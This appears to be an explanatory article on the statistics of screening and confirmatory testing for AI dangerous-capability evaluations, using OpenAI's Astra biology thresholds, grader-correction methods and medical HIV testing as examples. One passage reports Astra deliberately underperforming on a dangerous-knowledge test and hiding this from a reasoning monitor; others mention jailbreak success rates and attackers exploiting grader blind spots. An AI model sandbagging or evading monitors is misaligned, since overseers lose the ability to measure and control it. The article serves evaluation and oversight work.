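These numbers are less exact than they look. Doctors have had decades to practice, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that they still have no agreed method for setting a treatment threshold. The threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight each doctor gives to the risks.

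### How OpenAI set the thresholds for Astra's biology tests

OpenAI set thresholds for GPT-6 Astra differently. Under its framework, a model has High biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI thinks a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back, so it used four automated tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | Questions | Source of the threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
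|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

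The questions in ProtocolQA Open-Ended are about how to fix glaring errors added to published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that a fifth of the experts would beat. The tacit knowledge test uses a different and possibly stricter standard, since a group's most common answer is often right more often than a typical member's. None of the four thresholds is based on the harm a miss or a false alarm would do, or on the scores of models already known to be dangerous or safe. Comparing a model with experts is easy to understand, and OpenAI could do it before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. But the High threshold is about how much a model helps novices, and Active Site's trial suggested that a model can outscore most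 experts on paper without helping novices much in a laboratory. So nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a score above 31% on the virology test.

Astra's refusal-adjusted scores were above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, adding that further laboratory trials might change this. It had done the same with an earlier product, acknowledging in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it lacked "definitive evidence." Pauker and Kassirer's reasoning supports acting without confirmation, as OpenAI did here, if the probability of danger is substantial and the available confirmatory test is weak. Acting was also less burdensome than it would have been the first time, because OpenAI already had safeguards for models at this level. A later section covers what happens when a developer makes this choice repeatedly.

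For the Critical biology threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them. Its best scores, including those of a version trained not to refuse, were:

- 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 for predicting whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy will package successfully
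- 0.40 against 0.60 for predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein
- 0.45 against 0.75 for predicting how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals
- 12.58 against 9.40 for predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, where a lower score is better

OpenAI describes the thresholds for the last three as preliminary and difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and the last one also drew on a statistical baseline. A survey is a reasonable start when nobody has seen a model with the dangerous ability, but developers shouldn't treat experts' guesses as precise limits. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how well novices would do.

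### Scores close to a threshold

A test's questions are a sample of all the questions its authors could have written, so a model's score would be somewhat different on another set. For a score s on n independent questions, the standard error is

√[s × (1 − s) / n]

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, giving an interval of about 36% to 55%. This includes the 54% threshold. A model that would score 54% on average over many such question sets would do as badly as Astra about 4% of the time. The one High-level result below its threshold is therefore weaker reassurance than the nine-point gap suggests. By contrast, the virology score is more than ten standard errors above its threshold.

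When a model scores around 50%, getting an interval of five points on either side takes nearly 400 questions. TroubleshootingBench has 156, in groups of three about the same protocol. If a model tends to get all three right or all three wrong, the test has closer to 52 independent questions.

The thresholds are also uncertain. If the 12 experts who took TroubleshootingBench were a random sample, there is a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile, in which case the threshold would be too low even if OpenAI had used the best expert's score. However, the experts and the model answered questions from the same set, so an unusually hard selection would lower both scores. The comparison between them may therefore be more reliable than the separate margins of error suggest.

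When a miss is much worse than a needless confirmatory test, it makes sense to refer a model if the upper end of its interval reaches the threshold, even if its score does not. By that standard, Astra's result on ProtocolQA Open-Ended would be a reason for further testing.

Sampling error can raise or lower a score, but deliberate underperformance only lowers it. To test whether Astra could underperform on purpose, OpenAI told it to do so on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. This shows only that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but the 16-point drop is larger than the sampling error on any of the four High-level tests.

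The next model's High-level biology scores were slightly lower, and OpenAI still classified it as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) raised deliberate underperformance, mostly as a general worry. If a developer suspects it, OpenAI's framework recommends drawing out the model's abilities despite it, or using a cautious upper estimate of the true score.

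### Any, most or all

With several screens, evaluators also have to decide how many must be positive before a case goes on. Requiring only one gives the highest sensitivity, and requiring all of them gives the highest specificity. Böttcher and Felder set out the formulas for independent tests. If any positive is enough, a case escapes only when every test misses it:

Sensitivity (any) = 1 − the product of the tests' miss rates

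Specificity (any) = the product of their specificities

If all tests must be positive, the same rule applies as for tests in series, and the tests' sensitivities and false positive rates both multiply.

For two out of three, with sensitivities a, b and c:

Sensitivity (majority) = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

The specificity has the same form, with the three specificities in place of a, b and c.

The table shows results for three screens that each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The last two columns show their results on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which are harmful.

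| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Transcripts referred | Harmful transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen alone | 80.0% | 90.0% | 1,070 | 20 |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 72.9% | 2,782 | 0.8 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 97.2% | 367 | 10.4 |
| All three | 51.2% | 99.9% | 61 | 48.8 |

If a perfect confirmatory test again follows, the majority rule minimizes total loss when a miss is between about 8 and 250 times as bad as running a confirmatory test. Below that range, it is better to require all three positives, and above it, to act on any positive. It therefore makes sense for catastrophic risks that, under METR's template, a model goes on to further testing after a single failed benchmark. But under such a rule, ten independent screens of this kind would clear only 35% of safe models.

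The prior probability matters too. Böttcher and Felder work through two blood tests for prostate cancer, one with high sensitivity and the other with higher specificity, assuming that treating a man with cancer does nearly three times as much good as treating a healthy man does harm. They find that the best rule changes as the probability of cancer rises:

- Below 12%, doctors should not test.
- From 12% to 27%, they should treat only if both tests are positive.
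- From 27% to 44%, they should use the more sensitive test alone.
- From 44% to 63%, they should treat if either test is positive.
- Above 63%, they should treat without testing.

Specificity matters more when disease is unlikely, because most of the possible mistakes are then false alarms, while missed cases matter more when disease is likely. The order of the tests affects cost but not accuracy. If both tests must be positive, the more specific one goes first, because it produces fewer positives and so fewer men need the second.

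All these figures hold only if the screens make independent mistakes, and Böttcher and Felder warn that real results may be correlated. If three screens always agreed, every rule would give the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity as one screen. Astra's four High-level tests all ask written questions about laboratory problems, so a model that is good at one will probably be good at the others for the same reasons. Three positives out of these four tests are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent positives would be.

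Whether Astra tested positive also depends on the counting rule. It was positive under an "any" rule, negative under an "all" rule, and positive under a majority rule only after the adjustment for refusals, since its unadjusted scores passed just two of the four thresholds. OpenAI has no fixed counting rule, and its framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment." This lets staff give less weight to a faulty or saturated test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which results would have led to a different decision.

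### Safety buffers

The gap between one of Google's alert thresholds and the critical capability level above it is a safety buffer, which allows for progress between full assessments. Google gives no formula for its size, but a simple one would be

buffer = rate of progress × (time between tests + time needed to prepare safeguards) + margin for measurement error

Suppose a score of 60% marks the critical level and scores rise by three points a month. If full tests happen every three months, safeguards take two months to prepare and the margin of error is five points, the buffer should be 20 points, which puts the alert at 40%. If scores rose twice as fast, the alert would have to move down to 25%. A lower alert goes off more often for models that are well short of dangerous. A developer could avoid some of those false alarms by testing more often or by preparing safeguards in advance. OpenAI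 plans to start preparing safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, even before a formal decision.

A buffer works best when progress is steady, but progress in hacking has not been. Google's Gemini models went from solving six of 12 hard challenges to 11 in one generation, so an alert set at nine would have sounded only when the model had already reached 11. Biology scores have moved less. Astra got 0.528 on the gene therapy test and its predecessor got 0.529, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the following model and no clear jump in biological ability. A developer should therefore expect to need different buffers for different dangers, and should recalculate them as the pace of progress changes.

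The developer also has to be able to place both levels on the same scale, which can be hard. Google, for example, has tracked capability levels, which cover less severe harm than its critical levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at GovAI, points out that the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe," and that Google does not explain the difference. Without a clearer definition, nobody can estimate how much a model at the tracked level would have to improve to reach the critical level.

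### Moving a threshold after a model crosses it

OpenAI's thresholds for its Critical biology tests, like Google's alert thresholds, began as guesses, and OpenAI expects to change them as it learns more. It would be strange to keep a number from a survey of 14 people if better evidence contradicted it. Each time a developer runs a confirmatory test after a positive screen, it learns more about how often such screens are right. If they are nearly always wrong, a higher cutoff would save a lot of work.

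Raising the threshold takes far more evidence than a few false alarms. Suppose that ten models cross the threshold and a perfect confirmatory test clears all ten. Even if 26% of such models were dangerous, all ten would be cleared 5% of the time. If a miss is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the developer should keep referring models until it is confident that fewer than 0.5% of the flagged ones are dangerous. That would take about 600 consecutive clean results. A company that monitors conversations could collect 600 in an afternoon, but there will not be 600 independent frontier models to test. For whole models, then, a record of false alarms can't justify a higher threshold by itself. The developer would need another reason, such as a leak or a grading error that had inflated the scores.

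The confirmatory test can clear a model that crossed the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to raise the threshold to do it. When Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking, Google judged it on harder challenges and kept its safeguards in place. A higher threshold would not have changed Gemini 3 Pro's results on those challenges. It would mainly affect later models, which might be more capable and might then skip the confirmatory test.

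Dropping a test has the same effect as setting its threshold out of reach. OpenAI is considering dropping two of the three High-level biology tests that Astra passed, because they may be saturated. That is a sound reason, but Astra would then have passed only one of the two remaining tests, and the case for treating the same model as High would look weaker. A developer can avoid this by dropping the test but keeping the model's classification until a confirmatory test gives a reason to change it.

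The two Critical-level biology tests that OpenAI retired raise less suspicion. Astra scored far below the threshold on both, so retiring them did not hide a high score. OpenAI also keeps adding tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several labeled exploratory, including one that measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Trying out a test helps a developer learn what its scores mean, but the developer then sees scores before choosing a threshold. Fixing the threshold before testing the next model would mostly solve this problem.

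A developer can also keep the threshold where it is and relax the safeguards required above it. OpenAI's framework allows this if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The cost rule partly supports this, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this. OpenAI must confirm what the other company has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

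Changes to a threshold are hardest to trust when a developer makes them privately after seeing a score, because the developer benefits from a faster release if it decides that the alarm was false. The GovAI commentary notes that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed," without specifying when or what they would see. Regulators could instead set the cutoffs, as the US government does for workplace drug tests of federal employees. They would need to update the cutoffs often, though, because a fixed score on an AI benchmark can become uninformative within a year.

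## How can cheap and costly results be combined into one estimate?

An evaluator has a screening result for every case but a confirmed result for only some. The confirmed results are more accurate, but they mostly come from cases the screen flagged, so they don't represent the rest. Statisticians have several ways to combine the two kinds of result into one estimate of how common harm is, or of how well the screen works.

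### Verification bias

Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a cutoff. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the cutoff have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Accuracy figures based only on the men who had biopsies suffer from *verification bias*. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this bias makes the test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

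The same thing happens with the 10,000 transcripts, of which the grader flags 1,085. We assume for now that the experts make no mistakes. If they read only the flagged transcripts, they find 95 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones. Because the grader flagged every transcript they read, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, when it is really 95%, and its specificity appears to be zero.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes, it uses the share of positives among the verified cases to estimate how many there are among the unverified ones with the same screening result. If the grader flags F transcripts and leaves U unflagged, and the experts find that a share a of the flagged ones they read and a share b of the unflagged ones are harmful, then

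Sensitivity = (F × a) / (F × a + U × b)

Suppose the experts read every flagged transcript and a random fifth (1,783) of the unflagged ones, and find one harmful transcript in the unflagged sample. Counting only the transcripts they read would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 64%. But each unflagged transcript they read represents five. Multiplying those results by five gives 5 missed harmful transcripts and 8,910 correctly passed ones, which yields the true sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90%.

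The correction requires b, so the experts have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The natural design is to have them check all the flagged transcripts as well.

A small sample of negatives leaves the grader's sensitivity very uncertain. Suppose the experts read 500 of the 8,915 unflagged transcripts and find nothing harmful. If a share r of the unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^500, which falls to 5% when r is 0.6%. So at 95% confidence, there could be about 53 missed transcripts, and the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 95/148, or 64%. When no sampled transcript is harmful, three divided by the sample size approximates the upper limit on r.

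With only five harmful transcripts in the unflagged pile, a random sample of 500 would include none of them about three times in four. To show that the sensitivity was at least 90%, the experts would need to read more than 2,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a harmful one. The random fifth was also lucky to find exactly one. About a third of the time it would find none, making the estimated sensitivity 100%, and about a fifth of the time it would find two, making the estimate 90%. The simulation study on PSA-style testing concluded that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual with a good screen.

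Some AI evaluators check negatives. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents, audited equal numbers of attacks that its judge model had labeled as successes and as failures. None of the attacks labeled as failures had succeeded, but the paper rightly warns that this does not imply an error rate of zero. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample, with miss rates ranging from 11.4% for hacking to 33% for biology.

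Much of that sample was balanced between flagged and unflagged answers, so its results need reweighting. In the example, a sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts would contain about 44 harmful transcripts that the grader caught and, on average, 0.3 that it missed, so the unweighted sensitivity would be over 99%. If the 23.6% figure is unweighted, and unflagged answers outnumber flagged ones in the full results, the graders' true miss rate is higher.

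*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positives than for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The same problem could arise in AI safety evaluation if, to save money, experts checked the positives and a language model checked the negatives.

### Correcting a raw flag rate

An evaluator often wants to know how common harm is, and the flag rate is a poor guide because it includes false alarms. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 works backwards from it:

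True rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example grader, this gives (0.1085 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%, which is the true rate. The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

Even with a good J, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the grader's true specificity is 90%, the formula gives 2.2% when the evaluator assumes 91%, and −0.2%, which is impossible, when the evaluator assumes 89%.

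Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the flag rate, n is the number of cases the grader labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful cases that people labeled to measure the grader's accuracy. We treat the 10,000 transcripts as a sample of everything the model writes. If the evaluator knew the grader's accuracy exactly, the 95% interval would run from 0.3% to 1.7%. If experts estimated that accuracy by reading 1,000 random transcripts, the interval would run from 0% to 3.3%.

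Those 1,000 expert labels would give a better estimate without the grader. About ten of them would be "harmful," which gives a rate of 1% and an interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. Lee and colleagues work out when a grader is accurate enough for its results to be worth correcting. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of all cases are positive, and about 99% when 1% are. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

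The correction sometimes fails completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of an AI agent's conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula can't give a positive answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalog from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the formula to compare two experimental conditions. The correction reduced the apparent difference between them from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

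With the Rogan–Gladen formula, an evaluator can measure a grader's accuracy once and use the result on other data where harm is rarer or more common. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate stays unbiased as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption is risky when the evaluator moves to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Sharing the grader's accuracy figures between the two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse one was better.

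Using one accuracy estimate for both systems would also mislead in the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where a grader's labels gave attack success rates of 46% and 60% for two systems whose true rate was 50%. Correcting each rate with the grader's accuracy on that system gives 50% for both. Correcting both with the grader's average accuracy gives 38% and 62%, which are further from 50% than the raw rates.

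### Many grader labels and a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which dates from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the cases, and the evaluator uses it to measure how far the grader's average is off:

Estimate = grader's average on the unlabeled cases − average of (grader's label − human label) on the labeled cases

Suppose experts read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from 10,000 and find 10 harmful, while the grader flags 110 of the same 1,000. The grader's rate is 10 percentage points too high on this sample. It flags 975 of the other 9,000, or 10.8%, and subtracting 10 points gives an estimated harm rate of 0.8%.

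This estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, because the human labels measure its errors on the same kind of material. But a bad grader adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the grader a weight λ:

Estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the unlabeled cases − grader's average on the labeled cases)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. In the example, the best λ is only about 0.08, which gives an estimate of 0.99%.

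Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the number of cases is large. The table compares the methods on the 10,000 transcripts, with 1,000 expert readings for each method.

| Method | Transcripts the experts read | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,000 at random | 1.2 |
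| Plain PPI | 1,000 at random | 1.0 |
| Expert labels alone | 1,000 at random | 0.31 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1,000 at random | 0.30 |
| Expert labels, weighted by group size | 592 flagged, 408 unflagged | 0.17 |

For rare harm, then, the grader is much more useful for choosing what the experts read than for adjusting their answer afterwards. The last row uses the same idea as the Begg and Greenes design. The experts read a larger share of the flagged transcripts, and the evaluator weights each group's result by the group's size. A classical rule sets the split, giving each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Random sampling would need nearly four times as many expert readings to reach the same precision. The small standard error does not prove that the grader misses little harm. The experts would usually find nothing harmful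 in the 408 unflagged transcripts they read, but up to 0.7% of all unflagged transcripts could still be harmful.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a general rule for how much PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed. With plenty of grader labels, the fractional reduction is about the square of the correlation between the human and grader labels. For the example grader, this reduction depends greatly on prevalence.

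| Prevalence of harm | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Most published savings come from tasks near the top of this table, such as estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. They used a small model to predict a larger one's verdicts, and used the larger one mostly when the small one was unsure. This achieved the same precision with about 40% of the usual budget. Where the cheap rater's errors were too large, their method used the expensive rater every time. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) reports smaller savings from a similar method, which needed over 20% fewer GPT-4 labels on Chatbot Arena and nearly 15% fewer on another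 benchmark. In both comparisons the expensive rater was also a language model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a grader can replace experts on a dangerous subject.

Using the grader alone is cheaper, but its narrow confidence intervals can be badly wrong. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems. The 95% confidence intervals from one automatic metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels through PPI brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than the human labels gave alone.

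Grouping answers by the automatic grader's score before sampling them for human labeling captures most of the benefit of combining the two. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by score and took human labels from each group in proportion to its size. On human preference data, mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the groups. With the groups, even the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

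Liu and colleagues also tried assigning more human labels to groups where the grader's scores suggested more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from halving it to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the grader rated every answer in its top group as almost certainly good, so the method cut that group's human labels from 25 to five, but people judged only 77% of those answers good. A safety evaluator who has experts review only transcripts with uncertain grader scores could similarly miss failures among those the grader passes with high confidence. Setting a minimum number of expert reviews for every group would reduce that risk.

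### Audits that decide as they go when to stop

Auditors rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few cases, test more wherever the model fails, and stop when the answer seems clear. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the evaluator chose the sample size in advance, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes. An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary significance test and stops at the first positive result will eventually report a problem even if the model has none.

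*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a series of bets, in which the auditor bets that the model has a *failure mode*. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a target.

Suppose the target is 90% safe answers, and the auditor suspects that only 60% are safe in one group. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each unsafe answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Four unsafe answers in the first ten would bring the stake to about 22.

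If the model really gives 90% safe answers, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however the auditor uses past results to choose the next case, and whenever the auditor stops. So an auditor who declares a failure mode when the stake reaches 20 will wrongly declare one in a sound model at most 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor adjust the suspected failure rate during the audit, using only earlier results.

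Passing a model is harder. Zhou and colleagues set up a second hypothesis, that this auditor will find a failure mode within a set number of tests, and prove that nobody can usefully test it until the auditor has run that many. After that, good answers from the groups the auditor thinks weakest increase a second stake, and the audit ends when either stake reaches 20. A pass means that this auditor did not find a failure mode. It supports a claim that the model has none only if the auditor would find one whenever one exists.

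In a simulation with science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a model worse at chemistry. An auditor that started with information about the weakness exposed it in as few as 15 to 25 answers, but auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the flawed model. They also audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system's answers matched people's 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and usually needed fewer labels than auditors with no prior information about them.

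Evaluators need to take this kind of care with stopping and sampling rules even when they only want an average. When Liu and colleagues used early human labels to decide where to collect more, their ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Rare harms, fallible experts and attackers

An audit that looks for groups making up 5% of inputs would not find a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Random sampling can also miss rare harms. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks for serious misalignment, and people could read all 34 in a day. But if they also read 500 random unflagged tasks and found nothing, there could still be about 320 missed cases. They would have to read nearly 4,800 unflagged tasks and find nothing to show that the monitor had missed fewer cases than it flagged.

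Even rare expert mistakes can badly distort the combined estimate. If the fallible experts of the original example read all 10,000 transcripts, they would label 189 as harmful, 99 of them wrongly. The grader flagged about 95 of those 189, so its sensitivity would appear to be 50% when it is really 95%. Adding more expert labels would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. A second expert could recheck each apparent miss, but that helps only if the two experts make different mistakes, and psychiatrists who rated answers about suicide disagreed widely. Reviewers should also work without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the verdict, which may have biased people toward agreeing with it.

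Attackers look for harmful requests that the grader misses and then use them repeatedly, so a grader that caught 95% of last month's harmful requests might catch almost none of this month's. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then underestimate the rate of harmful requests if it still used last month's accuracy figures. PPI would stay unbiased if experts labeled a random sample of current traffic, but only for the period the sample covers, and the sample might miss a new attack that is still rare.

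Even in a controlled test, each attack needs its own correction. In one case from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps any that work, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for how often the grader's flags were right. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each harmful request, because a single flag is often wrong.

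All of these methods estimate a rate across many cases. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use them to learn that 1% of its answers are harmful, but not whether it could help a novice make a weapon. The developer also cannot estimate how often a screen of whole models misses a dangerous one, because there are too few cleared models to sample and laboratory trials take too long.

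## What does two-stage testing in medicine teach?

Unlike AI developers, medical laboratories rarely have too few cases. They screen millions of people, confirm many of the results, and can often find out later who was really ill. Their records show how two-stage testing works in practice and where it fails. The comparisons with AI are inferences, because the medical studies are not about testing AI models.

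### HIV and what to do when two tests disagree

American laboratories test blood for HIV in up to three steps. APHL's *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025), a guide from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, gives the current sequence:

1. The laboratory runs an antigen/antibody test, which detects both a protein of the virus and the antibodies people make against the virus. If nothing reacts, testing usually stops.
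2. If the first test reacts, the laboratory runs an antibody differentiation test. This looks only for antibodies and distinguishes HIV-1, the common type, from HIV-2, which is rare in the US. A clear positive counts as a diagnosis.
3. If the second test is negative or unclear, the laboratory runs a nucleic acid test, which looks for the virus's genetic material. If the virus is there, the person has a very recent infection. If not, the first result was probably a false alarm.

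The third step is needed because the screen can be right when the confirmatory test is wrong. The viral protein appears in the blood before antibodies do, so for a while after infection only the screen reacts. Laboratories used to stop after two steps, and some people with early infections got a negative result.

Geren, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Detection of Acute HIV Infection in Two Evaluations*, tried the three-step sequence on 37,876 people at high risk in New York, North Carolina and San Francisco. The screen was reactive for 654. The second test was negative or unclear for 99 of those, and the nucleic acid test found HIV in 55 of the 99. In a Phoenix emergency department, 12 of 37 newly diagnosed patients had early infections of this kind. The median level of virus in those 12 was more than 100 times that in the other 25. People are especially infectious at this stage, so the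 two-step procedure missed some of the patients most likely to infect others.

Early infections are a smaller share of cases in ordinary testing. *Routine HIV Test Results in 6 US Clinical Laboratories*, by Wesolowski, Chavez and colleagues, covers about five million blood specimens, of which 41,791 were reactive on the screen.

| Final result after a reactive screen | Specimens |
|---|---|
| HIV-1, with antibodies | 32,421 |
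| Early HIV-1 infection | 528 |
| HIV-2, or HIV of undetermined type | 93 |
| False alarm | 7,868 |
| Unresolved, because nobody ran the nucleic acid test | 881 |

At least 79% of the reactive screens were correct, even though fewer than 1% of all specimens were infected. By Bayes' rule, that requires a specificity of about 99.8%. A grader with 90% specificity would have wrongly flagged half a million of the same specimens. Where HIV is rarer still, most positives from even a very good test are wrong. *A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm* cites a 2003 survey of 82,290 pregnant women in Japan, in which seven women had HIV and only 8.3% of the positive screens were correct.

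Prevalence also affects how likely a person is to be infected when the tests disagree. The six American laboratories resolved 8,396 disagreements between the first two tests and found infections in about 6% of them. At the high-risk clinics, which used an older second test, the figure was 56%. Someone who always believed the second test would usually be right about the laboratories' disagreements but wrong about more than half of those at the clinics.

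Two tests can also agree and both be wrong. *Navigating false positive HIV test results* (Kaewpoowat, Stulken and colleagues, 2025) describes a pregnant woman whose screen and antibody test were both positive. This was enough for a diagnosis under the standard sequence, and she started treatment, which lasted two days. But she had little reason to expect HIV, and a nucleic acid test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, found none. Repeating the original two tests on fresh blood gave the same positive results, which ruled out a mislabeled tube but not a flaw in the tests. A different manufacturer's screen and further nucleic acid tests were negative, and her doctors concluded that she did not have HIV.

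The antibody test counted reactions to two viral proteins as two pieces of evidence, but one protein is a fragment of the other, so an antibody to the fragment can react with both. Astra's four overlapping tests of laboratory troubleshooting may have a similar weakness.

The HIV testing procedure applies to AI better than its numbers do. APHL's guide includes a table giving an interpretation and a next step for each combination of results. If the second test is negative and the third is missing, the interpretation is "inconclusive," and the laboratory asks for more blood. A developer could write and publish such a table before testing a model, without data from a large population.

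Such a table might have helped with Gemini 3 Pro, which crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking but failed all the harder challenges. An HIV laboratory would run a third test after mixed results like these. For hacking, the third test could be a trial in which a person carries out the stages of an attack that the model can't manage alone.

No such trial would be as conclusive as finding the virus itself. Even the nucleic acid test can miss infections. According to CDC's *Technical Update for HIV Nucleic Acid Tests Approved for Diagnostic Purposes*, it can't detect an infection in the first 10 to 33 days, and preventive drugs can push the virus below detectable levels. But doctors know roughly when the test can miss an infection and can test again. An AI evaluator who gets a negative result usually doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

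### Prenatal screening and rare conditions

Since 2011, pregnant women have been able to have a blood test that screens for genetic conditions in the fetus by examining fragments of DNA from the pregnancy. To confirm a positive result, a doctor samples the amniotic fluid or placental tissue, a procedure that carries a small risk of miscarriage.

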